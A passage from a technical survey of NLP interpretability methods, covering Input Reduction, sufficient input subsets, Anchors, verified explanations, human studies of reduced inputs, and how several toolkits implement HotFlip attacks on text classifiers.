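Carter and colleagues prove that masking any one word of a subset takes the output below τ, because the search has already tried each such deletion and even the best one left the output too low. They also prove that the subset is the smallest sufficient one among those the search visited, though a smaller one may exist among those it did not visit. The method needs no gradients, but finding k subsets in a text of p words takes on the order of p²k runs of the model.

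The threshold makes a large difference to the toy example. With τ = 0.85 and a blank as the mask, "not" fails at 0.574 and "not boring" passes at 0.909, so the method returns "not boring". With τ = 0.5 it returns no words, because the blank review already passes. Carter and colleagues regard such a prediction as a default decision that is hard to attribute to any particular words, so returning no words seems better than returning "not".

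### Building a set from nothing

Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, work in the opposite direction. They want to know which earlier words a language model needs in order to predict the next one. Their greedy search starts with no words and repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of the model's original prediction:

S⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ = S⁽ⁿ⁾ ∪ argmaxₖ p(y | S⁽ⁿ⁾ ∪ k)

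It stops when that prediction ranks first. In a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the death penalty, GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality".

Starting with no words and adding them one at a time takes little computation when few words are enough, because the model only processes short texts. For a transformer, finding m words among t takes on the order of m³t operations, compared with t² for one run on the full text. Vafa and colleagues criticise Input Reduction and similar deletion methods as inefficient and not aimed at sufficient explanations. The criticism about efficiency is fair for long texts. The criticism about sufficiency applies to the method's aim more than its outcome, since a reduced input is always sufficient for the model to predict the same label.

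The search still guarantees only a sufficient set, and it can miss words that matter only in combination. Suppose it has to reach a probability of 0.85 on "not a boring film". It adds "film", then "a", then "not", because "boring" lowers the score until "not" is present. It adds "boring" last and returns the whole review. Deleting words from the full text instead finds "not boring". Carter and colleagues chose backward selection for this reason.

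Every method that removes words runs the model on texts unlike its training data. Vafa and colleagues found that when GPT-2 was given only the word "the", placed somewhere after the first position, it predicted another "the". They corrected this by fine-tuning the model on texts with randomly missing words, which did not hurt its predictions on complete texts. The explanation then describes the fine-tuned model, which may not use words exactly as the original does.

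### Anchors

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published Anchors in 2018. It keeps a few words fixed, replaces others at random, and measures how often the prediction survives. An earlier version, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), defines the precision of a set of words A as

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z contains A)

where x is the original text and z a randomly altered one. That version looks for the shortest set with high precision. In the later method, as *MAnchors* (2025) sets it out, the precision must reach a threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, and among the sets that qualify, Anchors aims for the one with the highest coverage. Coverage is the share of altered texts that contain the set.

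*A Sea of Words* (2022) gives an example of four words from a restaurant review that have a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. It also proves that Anchors gives meaningful explanations for simple if-then rules, except that it can leave out a word that the text repeats too often, presumably because some copy of the word usually remains after the random replacement.

There are too many possible sets of words to check. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes the search as similar to a beam search, adding one word at a time to the best candidates. Estimating each candidate's precision takes many runs of the model, and the guarantee holds only for the chosen way of altering texts.

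That choice can determine the explanation. If Anchors blanks out words in "not a boring film", "not" alone has a precision of 1, because every text that contains it and any of the other three words is classified as positive. This explanation is as unhelpful as Input Reduction's. If Anchors can also replace "boring" with "great", some of the altered texts are classified as negative, and the precision of "not" falls below 1.

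Bassan, Eliav and Gur tested Anchors and sufficient input subsets on BERT classifiers. They replaced all the words a method had not selected with either BERT's mask token or random tokens, and checked whether the prediction stayed the same.

| Dataset | Method | Time per text | Share of text kept | Holds with masks | Holds with random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Anchors | 22.4 s | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% |
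| IMDB | Sufficient input subsets | 14.9 s | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% |
| SNLI | Anchors | 94.8 s | 10.0% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
| SNLI | Sufficient input subsets | 23.1 s | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% |

A set that is sufficient under one kind of replacement is often insufficient under another. On SNLI, both methods' sets remained sufficient less than half the time. Anchors also failed to finish within ten minutes on a fifth of the IMDB reviews.

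They instead train the classifier to output a sufficient set along with its label. Producing the set takes about a thousandth of a second per text, and with masks the sets were sufficient 98.1% of the time on IMDB and 95.9% on SNLI. But the sets were larger, at 29% and 39% of the text, and the classifier lost up to 0.9 points of accuracy. The method also can't explain an existing classifier without retraining it.

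### Proving that a set is sufficient

The strongest guarantee is that the prediction stays the same for every permitted change to the other words. Sampling can't establish this, so these methods use verifiers, programs that prove a network's output stays within bounds for a whole range of inputs.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, describe the standard search. It goes through the features once in a fixed order and drops each one if the verifier proves that the rest are still sufficient. One pass guarantees a minimal set because fixing fewer features allows more changes, so a feature that can't be dropped now can't be dropped later. Input Reduction lacks this property. For example, "boring" is sufficient for a negative label, but adding "not" makes the label positive. The set found by the verified search may not be the smallest possible, because the order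 affects which minimal set it finds.

*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find the smallest set of words that keeps a text classifier's label fixed under any permitted change to the other words. One of its two algorithms starts with a small candidate set and uses a verifier to search for a counterexample, which is a permitted change that alters the label. Any valid explanation must contain at least one of the words that changed. The algorithm therefore picks the smallest set that includes a changed word from every counterexample found so far, and repeats until the verifier finds no more. The other algorithm searches through combinations of words, and its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

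The range of permitted changes has to be small, because if any change were possible, the explanation would usually be the whole text. La Malfa and colleagues therefore let each word's embedding vary only within a box around its nearest neighbours. The box also contains points that match no word, so the proof can need more words than it would if only real words could be substituted.

They used this test on Anchors and found that high precision is a much weaker guarantee than proof. For a small fully connected network on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the anchors had an average precision of 0.996, but only 12.5% of them passed. For a convolutional network, the precision was 0.995 and none passed. An anchor fails if there is even one bad replacement, and Anchors does not guarantee that there are none. Their method can also repair an anchor by adding the fewest words that make it provably sufficient.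 The experiments covered 40 texts of up to 100 words.

Computation time is the main obstacle to using such methods on larger models, since even one query to the verifier is an NP-complete problem. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues reduce this time by merging neurons that behave alike and verifying the smaller network first. They bound the error from merging, so any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, they split some merged neurons and try again. This cut the average time from 208 seconds to 122 on handwritten digits, and from about six and a half hours to under three on traffic signs.

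Boumazouza and colleagues drop many features at once. They compute an upper limit on how much each feature could help another label overtake the predicted one, then add up the limits for a batch. If the total is too small to change the label, they drop the whole batch. On one traffic-sign network, their method kept 322 features on average after 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 after 185 seconds for the best earlier method. On another, it was also faster but kept more features, 333 compared with 313. This fast stage doesn't prove that its sets are minimal; they have to run the slower method afterwards to do that. The main experiments in both papers are on images. Boumazouza and colleagues argue that their algorithms also support discrete inputs such as one-hot vectors, but they did not test them on text.

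## How people and models respond to reduced inputs, and why they differ

Feng and colleagues ran Input Reduction on the validation sets of SQuAD, SNLI and VQA, a dataset of questions about pictures. Their LSTM-based models, typical of the period before large pretrained transformers, were DrQA for SQuAD, BiMPM for SNLI, and Show, Ask, Attend and Answer for VQA. A single word was often enough to keep the prediction. The reduced questions averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD and 2.30 on VQA, and the reduced SNLI hypotheses averaged 1.50.

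According to one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 in a new lighting system by Nikola Tesla, who spent the money on experiments in Colorado Springs instead. DrQA answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly, with a confidence of 0.78. Input Reduction cut the question to "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

Overall, confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA, but it could fall further on individual examples. BiMPM was 0.977 confident that "Two man is dancing on the street" contradicts the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street". When the first sentence was reduced to "dancing", the model still predicted a contradiction, with confidence 0.706. A person would say that "dancing" follows from the premise.

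### What people made of the fragments

For each task, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the originals and another answered the reduced versions. In a separate test, workers saw each original with two equally short versions, one from Input Reduction and one with words deleted at random, and chose which short version they preferred. In the last column, 50% means no preference.

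| Task | People on originals | People on reduced inputs | Chose reduced over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

The models would score 100% on both versions, because the sample contains only their correct predictions.

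People's accuracy on neutral pairs hardly changed, but they may not have understood the fragments, since "neutral" is a sensible answer when the hypothesis contains almost no information. A tendency to answer "neutral" would also explain why accuracy fell most on entailment pairs, to below the one-third expected from guessing.

Accuracy on contradictions fell by less than 16 points, perhaps because people can easily guess the intended conflict from some of the reduced inputs. For a premise about a man in a black shirt, Input Reduction cut "the man is wearing a blue shirt" to "blue". For one about a man adjusting dials, it cut "a man is sleeping" to "sleeping". Some reduced inputs are therefore less meaningless than Feng and colleagues suggest, although others, such as "are" for "there are vehicles", are as meaningless as "did".

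People chose the reduced and random versions about equally often, except on VQA, where they favoured the reduced questions, and on entailment, where they leaned towards the random ones. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) got a clearer result by asking people to answer the questions, using 100 SQuAD examples and BERT. People scored an F1 of 41.6 on the reduced questions and 26.5 on randomly shortened ones, so the reduced questions kept some useful information.

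Longpre and colleagues also concluded that BERT's reduced questions were no easier for people than DrQA's. However, their table lists Feng and colleagues' result for people on DrQA's reduced questions, 31.72, as a percentage of exactly correct answers, when it is an F1 score. People's F1 scores were somewhat higher on BERT's reduced questions than on DrQA's (41.6 against 31.7), but the people in Longpre and colleagues' study also scored higher on the original questions (91.2 against 80.6).

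### The Broncos question

Feng and colleagues also show a reduction step by step. A SQuAD paragraph says that the Panthers prepared for the Super Bowl at San Jose State's practice facility and the Broncos at Stanford University. DrQA gave the correct answer, Stanford University, at every step below. The two confidences at each step are for the start and end of the answer.

| Question | Start | End | Next word to delete |
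|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

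Deleting "Broncos" first makes the question unanswerable, because no other word identifies the team. The model ranked that word as the least important, and the model's confidence hardly changed until "Where" was deleted. It seems to have relied much more on the question word than on the team name. Asking where the Panthers practised would help test this, since a model that did not use the team name would still answer "Stanford University".

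The importance score for "Broncos" was accurate in this case, since the word mattered little to the model, and anyone who looked at the scores for the full question could have noticed the problem. Feng and colleagues point out that other faults appear only after several deletions, partly because deleting words changes the importance of those that remain. Scores for the full text can't reveal those faults.

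### Overconfidence

Feng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to model overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving the correct label a probability near 1, but it never teaches the model to be less confident about a text that should have no label.

One possible cause is overfitting. Late in training, a model can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate. To test this, Feng and colleagues ran Input Reduction on copies of DrQA saved after each pass through the training data. The early copies gave similar results, so stopping training sooner would not solve the problem.

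Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, wouldn't solve it either. It divides all of a model's scores by one number, chosen to match confidence to accuracy on held-out examples. This leaves the order of the labels unchanged, so a fragment that kept its label before the correction keeps it afterwards.

Overconfidence also can't be the whole explanation, because Input Reduction can produce meaningless inputs even when the model isn't overconfident. It reduced "not a boring film" to "not" for the toy classifier, whose confidence was then only 0.574. A classifier has to choose a label for every text, however short, and Input Reduction checks only whether the label stays the same. Overconfidence may explain DrQA's 0.91 confidence in its answer to "did", but not why the answer was still the experiments in Colorado Springs.

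Longpre and colleagues tested the overconfidence explanation with BERT and XLNet, two pretrained transformers. Earlier studies had found that the confidence of such models matches their accuracy better, even on unfamiliar data, so their reduced inputs should have been longer and easier to understand, but they were hardly longer. The average SQuAD question shrank from 11.54 words to 2.32 with BERT and 2.65 with XLNet, compared with 2.04 with DrQA. On SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions, the average fell from 17.43 words to 1.05 with XLNet.

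In 85% of the SQuAD cases, BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original, partly because each step of the search deletes the word whose removal leaves confidence highest. Longpre and colleagues found no evidence that poor calibration explains reduced inputs. Their result shows that better overall calibration isn't enough to prevent overconfidence on the odd fragments that Input Reduction finds. Calibration is an average over many predictions, so a well-calibrated model can still be far too confident on these fragments.

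### Text unlike the training data

Another explanation is that reduced inputs are unlike the training data, so the model's response to them may have little to do with how it classifies ordinary sentences. In an example from *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a blank token lowered this to 0.890, which makes the comma look like evidence of a positive review.

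Instead of leaving a gap, they average the model's output over all the words that could plausibly fill it:

p(y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ p(y | w, x₋ᵢ) · p(w | x₋ᵢ)

Here x₋ᵢ is the text without word i, and BERT gives the probability that word w would fill the gap. The average for the missing comma is 0.978, so the comma hardly matters.

Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of importance score by replacing words in order of importance and measuring how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. A smaller area under the confidence curve means a faster fall, and so better scores. On 700 film-review sentences, the area was 0.497 with their method and 0.528 with blanks. The improvement is small, and the test may favour their method because both use BERT to choose replacement words.

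This argument does not fit Feng and colleagues' results very well. Kim and colleagues expect strange text to lower the model's confidence and so make unimportant words look important. With Input Reduction, confidence fell only slightly on two of the three tasks and rose on the third. The method searches for deletions that have little effect on the model, so it would tend to avoid those that lower confidence. But it could succeed so often only if many strange texts leave confidence high.

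Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make a more general argument in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that deleting words causes the change in a trained model's output. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, while its output on unfamiliar text also depends on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. For example, if someone trains a classifier on single words and then explains its predictions by replacing each word with a mask token, every explanation depends on the model's output for the mask, which it never saw in training.

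They propose adding shortened texts to the training data. For every training example, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, with the original label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. To measure its effect on fragments, they searched for the fragment on which the model was most confident and calculated

f(y | full text) − f(y | fragment)

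On SNLI, with BERT and a random search, the model was on average 1.5 percentage points more confident on the best fragments than on full texts before the extra training, and 15.4 points less confident afterwards. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to matter a great deal on SNLI, but the change was small on the other four datasets in the main comparison.

If random starting weights largely determined how a model handles fragments, two copies trained from different starting points would reduce the same question in different ways. Longpre and colleagues trained ten SQuAD models with different random seeds and compared their reduced questions in pairs, using the measure

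Σ min(Xₙ, Yₙ) / Σ max(Xₙ, Yₙ)

where Xₙ and Yₙ are the numbers of times that word n appears in each question. "Who the defeat the" and "who defeat" share two words out of a possible four, so they score 50%. The ten models' reduced questions averaged 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for randomly shortened questions, and were identical 33.6% of the time. The random seed clearly affects which words remain, but most of the result comes from something the models have in common.

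### Words that give the label away

Such models share training data. The experiments with universal triggers showed that some words in SNLI are much more common under one label than under the others. If a single word is enough for a model to predict the label, Input Reduction can delete everything else.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge these artefacts but attribute the behaviour mainly to overconfidence. They stress that earlier work trained models without the premises, whereas they removed words only when testing a trained model. But a model trained on complete pairs can still learn that certain words usually go with "contradiction", so this difference doesn't rule out shortcuts. Another of their results fits the shortcut explanation well. They took 50 reduced SNLI inputs per label from BiMPM and gave them to the Decomposable Attention Model, which has a different design but was trained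 on the same dataset. It made the same prediction as BiMPM 81.3% of the time.

Longpre and colleagues tested whether fragments also transfer between datasets. They trained BERT on six question-answering datasets, with questions from sources including crowd workers, search logs and quiz shows. The fragments transferred fairly well, whereas they should have been of little use to a model trained on another dataset if the quirks of each dataset were responsible. A model trained on news articles scored an F1 of 78.2 on full SQuAD questions, 61.3 on questions reduced by a SQuAD model, and 22.8 on randomly shortened ones.

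Averaged over all pairings, the reduced questions closed 46.6% of the gap between random and full questions. The paper's introduction overstates this result by describing it as performing "nearly as well" as on full inputs. Models trained on different datasets also tended to keep the same words. The overlap was above the random level for every pair of datasets with BERT, and for all but one with XLNet.

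Longpre and colleagues conclude that bias specific to a dataset does not explain reduced inputs, and that fragments may carry useful signals that people can't interpret. But their test can't rule out shortcuts that work on all the datasets. Apart from the empty question, the most common reduced inputs on SQuAD were "what", "?", "who", "how" and "when". Wallace and colleagues had already found that question-answering models look for the type of answer that the question word calls for. If a paragraph contains only one date, "when" is enough to find the answer to any question about a date. This strategy would transfer well to another dataset, even though the model would use little of the question.

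They also report that 40% of the reduced SQuAD questions were empty, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that reduced questions matched randomly shortened ones only about 1% of the time. When a reduced question has no words left, its randomly shortened version is also empty, so the two should often have matched. Perhaps the comparison left out the empty questions.

### Training a model to be unsure

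Since Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, they tried to reduce it directly by making the model less certain about reduced inputs. They measured uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ p log p

which is highest when every label has the same probability. With two labels, its maximum is 0.693. The toy classifier's output for "a great film" has an entropy of 0.286, while its output for "not" has an entropy of 0.682 and is already almost as uncertain as possible.

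They first reduced every training example, keeping all the shortest versions that the beam search found. They then fine-tuned the model to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum covers the ordinary examples x with their correct labels y, and the second covers the reduced inputs x̃. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA. Training alternated between two batches of ordinary examples and two batches of reduced ones. After this training, Input Reduction stopped earlier, and accuracy on full texts hardly changed.

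| Task | Reduced length before | Reduced length after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71 | 85.72 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61 | 61.54 |

The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence in its answer was 0.52 instead of 0.91. "What color is the flower?" kept almost all its words.

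People also mostly did better on the new reduced inputs. Their F1 on SQuAD rose from 31.72 to 51.61, and their accuracy on VQA rose from 40.60% to 51.85%. The changes on SNLI were smaller. Accuracy rose from 27.66% to 32.37% on entailment pairs and from 60.60% to 63.90% on contradiction pairs, but fell from 52.66% to 50.50% on neutral pairs.

Part of the gain must come from having more words to read. The comparison with random deletions controls for this, because both versions have the same length. People now chose the reduced version over the random one 62.75% of the time on SQuAD, up from 53.70%, and the figure rose by seven to eight points for each SNLI label. On VQA it barely rose, from 61.60% to 61.88%, so the better answers there may come more from length than from a better choice of words.

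Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths did not work. It improved neither accuracy nor the length of the reduced inputs, so the method seems to need the particular fragments that fool the model. Random deletions did have a large effect on SNLI in Hase and colleagues' experiments, but they kept the original labels instead of maximising entropy, and they measured confidence rather than length. (With so few words left, the original label is often impossible to infer, so a model trained this way also learns to be less certain.)

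The fine-tuned models give more readable fragments, but this doesn't mean they understand questions better. Longpre and colleagues applied a similar entropy penalty to BERT from the start of fine-tuning, mixing equal numbers of ordinary and reduced questions, and tested the models on 12 datasets. People's F1 on the reduced SQuAD questions rose from 41.6 to 60.7. The models' F1 fell by an average of 0.2 points on the dataset they had trained on and by 2.7 points (95% confidence interval ±1.1) on the others. On Jia and Liang's adversarial version of SQuAD, it fell by 0.6 points.

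Results varied widely around the averages. The model trained on SQuAD gained 3.1 points on the adversarial test, while the one trained on SearchQA lost 4.0 on that test and 5.9 on other datasets. If models rely on clues such as question words, and these clues often lead to the right answer, discouraging their use would reduce accuracy somewhat. The penalty seems to have failed to make models generalise better, but it may be worth the lost accuracy to someone who wants a model that is less certain about incomplete questions.

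### Large language models and missing words

Whether newer models still answer from fragments depends a great deal on the benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from pairs of sentences and asked eight large language models whether the second sentence followed from the first. They used MNLI, a crowdsourced dataset similar to SNLI, and ANLI, whose authors asked workers to write hypotheses that would fool strong models. Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that remains,

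R = 100 · (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

where s_clean and s_pert are the scores with and without the nouns, and c is the score from guessing. They also tested new examples written by two other language models, some in the style of MNLI and some without its best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. These are the values of R for most of the models, with RoBERTa, an older fine-tuned model, for comparison.

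| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New, MNLI style | New, without clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 | not tested | not tested |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

The language models kept no more of their MNLI performance than RoBERTa did, and size made little difference, with OLMo's 7B version scoring 68 on MNLI. Memorised test questions are an unlikely cause, because the new examples, based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, show the same pattern. Removing everything except nouns and verbs, which also removes "not" and "never", reversed the advantage of the MNLI-style examples in all seven models tested this way. This strongly suggests that the models use clues in the wording.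 However, the evidence is limited because most of the new examples had only one human annotator, the examples without clues were also longer, and Grok's figures come from only 400 examples per task.

The models can still do the task properly, since all eight scored between 93% and 98% on the new examples without clues when the nouns were present. Answering correctly from a fragment therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on that fragment when it has the whole text.

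Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also found that damaged text pushed many models towards a single answer. With nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a single label to 87% of MNLI pairs, up from 52%, and Muse Glimmer 30B did so for at least 96%. The table's figures for these models correct for this tendency where possible. The tendency could produce very short reduced inputs even when the remaining words hold no clue to the label, because if a model gives one label to nearly all broken text, a sentence that already has that label can lose almost any word and keep it.

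*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removes words by fixed rules, whether or not the model needs them, while Input Reduction looks for words the model can do without. *CAVEWOMAN* gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, questions from five benchmarks with progressively more words missing. Removing only words such as articles and prepositions already lowered accuracy. Keeping only nouns and numbers, or only the first 15 of them, lowered it much further, in some cases to single digits. A maths problem without its verbs may no longer contain enough information to solve it, so failure is often the right response. These results don't conflict with those from Input Reduction, where the effect also depends on which words are removed. BERT's F1 on SQuAD questions was 87.7 both before and after reduction, but only 26.4 when the questions were shortened at random.

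The closest recent equivalent of Input Reduction for language models is a method for shortening prompts, described in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026). The method starts with a prompt that contains worked examples and deletes pieces of the examples, large pieces first. It keeps a deletion only if the model's output on two test inputs still matches the output from the full prompt. It needs no gradients. Across six models, it removed an average of 65.3% of the characters, with a range of 38.4% to 87.3% across runs. It could remove the most text from prompts for the two largest models.

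The remaining text made much more sense than "did". The shortened examples mostly kept labels, declared conditions and logical formulas, and lost ordinary prose. But the task was to produce logical formulas, so the prose may have been redundant. The study used only one set of examples, 1,749 characters long, and two test inputs, so the percentages may not apply to other prompts.

Some models can also work out what is missing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. All 12 beat random guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. When models wrote out their reasoning, they sometimes used superficial tricks, such as picking the "messiest" number. More often, they recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options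 or guessed the missing question.

For ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in meaning in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly and 9% of cases where it answered wrongly. The written reasoning passed three basic checks, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. If the reasoning is roughly accurate, answering from part of an input can take skill. It is harder to say this of DrQA when it answers the reduced question "did", because that word gives almost nothing to infer the full question from.

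Models that process pictures show the clearest recent case of confidence without evidence. Feng and colleagues removed words from the question, but *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) left out the picture instead. Four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, still kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks, and often described pictures that weren't there. These percentages include lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%, a model that falls from 80% to 60% keeps 75% of its accuracy but only 64% of its accuracy above chance.

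Shortcuts in the questions explain some of this. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Prompting also mattered. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell markedly when the researchers told it there was no picture and asked it to guess.

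A recent remedy resembles Feng and colleagues' entropy training but lets the model decline to answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training ten base models to do this when the picture was blank or unrelated to the question. The rate of unsupported answers to such pictures fell from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. The training eliminated these answers for blank pictures, and the remaining failures involved real pictures of the right kind that didn't match the question. The models also began to decline some questions that had suitable pictures.

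## How AllenNLP Interpret, TextAttack and LIT run and display the two methods

Researchers can try HotFlip or Input Reduction with existing software. AllenNLP Interpret is a toolkit that extends AllenNLP, a library for language-processing research from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). TextAttack is a library of attacks that users run from a terminal or a script. The Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), from Google's PAIR research team, is a browser dashboard for examining models. The three tools use the same method names for different computations, so their results can't be compared with each other or with those in the original papers.

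### Four attacks called HotFlip

The original HotFlip compares every replacement at every position and takes the best one. AllenNLP's version first finds the token whose gradient has the largest L2 norm, then picks the replacement for that token with the best first-order estimate. For a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 40,000 words, it compares 40,000 swaps instead of 800,000. It repeats both steps until the prediction changes, and never replaces the same token twice. It does not replace punctuation or special tokens, but it does not require a replacement to keep the original word's meaning or part of speech, and it does not limit the number of swaps.

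The gradient norm measures how sensitive the model is to changes at a position, regardless of whether substituting any word in the vocabulary would change the score much. In the toy classifier, the norm can't rank the positions. The gradient of the score for "a great film" is (1, −4.2) at all three words, so each has a norm of 4.32 and the program's tie-breaking rule determines which position is chosen.

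| Word replaced first | Swaps made | Final text | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a → not | not great film | −1.8 |
| great | great → not, a → great | great not film | −1.8 |
| film | film → not | a great not | −1.7 |

The same tie occurs in any classifier that starts by adding or averaging its word embeddings. Gradient-times-embedding importance does separate the words, with 2 for "great", 0.1 for "film" and 0 for "a". That is the right order for an explanation, but it would be a poor way to choose which word to attack first, because starting with "great" is the only option that needs two swaps.

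TextAttack's version of HotFlip is closer to the original. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), who introduced the library, describe every attack as a combination of four parts: a transformation that generates edits, constraints that rule some of them out, a goal function that defines success, and a search method. TextAttack's HotFlip combines gradient-based swaps with a beam search of width 10. It keeps the original paper's rules on similarity, part of speech and stop words, and also limits the attack to changing at most two words, each only once.

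Ebrahimi and colleagues reported making 41 examples "with one or two flips", and TextAttack turned that result into its two-word limit.

A less visible setting probably matters more. TextAttack's recipe takes only the replacement that the gradient ranks first, and checks similarity and part of speech afterwards. If that replacement fails, the recipe doesn't try the next one down. Suppose the toy vocabulary also contained "good", with the embedding (1.5, 0). It would be an acceptable replacement for "great", since both are adjectives and their cosine similarity is 1. But the gradient's first choice for "great" is "not", which fails both tests. The first choice for "film" is also "not", and "a" is a stop word, so the attack ends without trying anything. A search that applied the constraints first would find great → good. (It wouldn't change the label, since "a good film" scores 1.9.)

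Without constraints, the swaps with the largest estimates tend to be far from the original word, so this filter should reject most of them. A low success rate from TextAttack's HotFlip may therefore reflect the short list of candidates more than the classifier's robustness. Users can set a longer list.

LIT's HotFlip looks for the smallest set of token replacements that changes the prediction. According to PAIR's *Components and Features*, it works with classifiers and regression models. For regression models, the user sets a threshold and the attack tries to move the output across it. The model has to supply its token gradients and embedding table.

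A fourth attack named HotFlip, a class in the open-source text-attack library OpenAttack, doesn't use gradients. It goes through the sentence from left to right, tries a list of substitutes for each word, and returns the first text that changes the prediction. It needs only the predicted label, so it is a black-box attack, although its documentation cites "HotFlip: White-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classification".

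OpenAttack's code also has what looks like a bug. Each substitution overwrites the program's only copy of the sentence, so if none of a word's substitutes works, the last one stays in the text when the search moves to the next word. If the search succeeds at the tenth word, the result can contain nine earlier replacements that did not change the label when the program tried them. Any "HotFlip" results produced with this class come from a simple synonym search.

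### The label, the gradient and the embedding table

The original HotFlip needs the correct label, but someone who types a sentence into a demo has usually not supplied one. *AllenNLP Interpret* solves this by treating the model's own prediction as the label:

1. Run the model on the text and take the label with the highest probability.
2. Attach this label to the text as if it were the correct answer.
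3. Run the model again with the label, which gives a loss, and start the backward pass.
4. Record the gradient when it reaches the embedding layer. A hook, which is a function that PyTorch runs automatically at a chosen point in the backward pass, does the recording.

Only the second step depends on the kind of output, and for a classifier it takes about three lines of code. The hook works the same way for simple word vectors and BERT, so the methods don't need a separate gradient calculation for each model.

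Because AllenNLP's HotFlip uses the predicted label, an attack can succeed by correcting the model's mistake. If the model has wrongly classified a favourable review as negative, for example, HotFlip looks for a swap that makes the label positive. This is useful for studying what the prediction depends on, but it would be misleading to count such a case as an adversarial example.

When a model's output has several parts, the toolkit creates a separate labelled example for each part. A model that tags the names of people, organisations and places in a sentence has a separate loss for each name, so a user can run Input Reduction on a single tag without requiring the sentence's other tags to stay the same.

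HotFlip compares the embeddings of possible replacements, but some models have no fixed table of word embeddings to search. ELMo, an early contextual model, for example, builds a vector for each word from its characters and then adjusts it to fit the sentence. AllenNLP Interpret builds a substitute table by passing a list of words through the part of the model that ignores context and saving the results. The gradient still passes back through the layers that use context, so HotFlip's estimate of a replacement's effect takes the rest of the sentence into account.

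Building this table takes time and memory, so the software limits it to 5,000 words by default. A model with its own table doesn't have this limit. If a model needs the substitute table, the attack can miss an effective swap only because the replacement word isn't in it. Comparing a contextual model with a simpler one therefore isn't quite fair unless both attacks draw on the same words.

### Deleting words to keep or change the label

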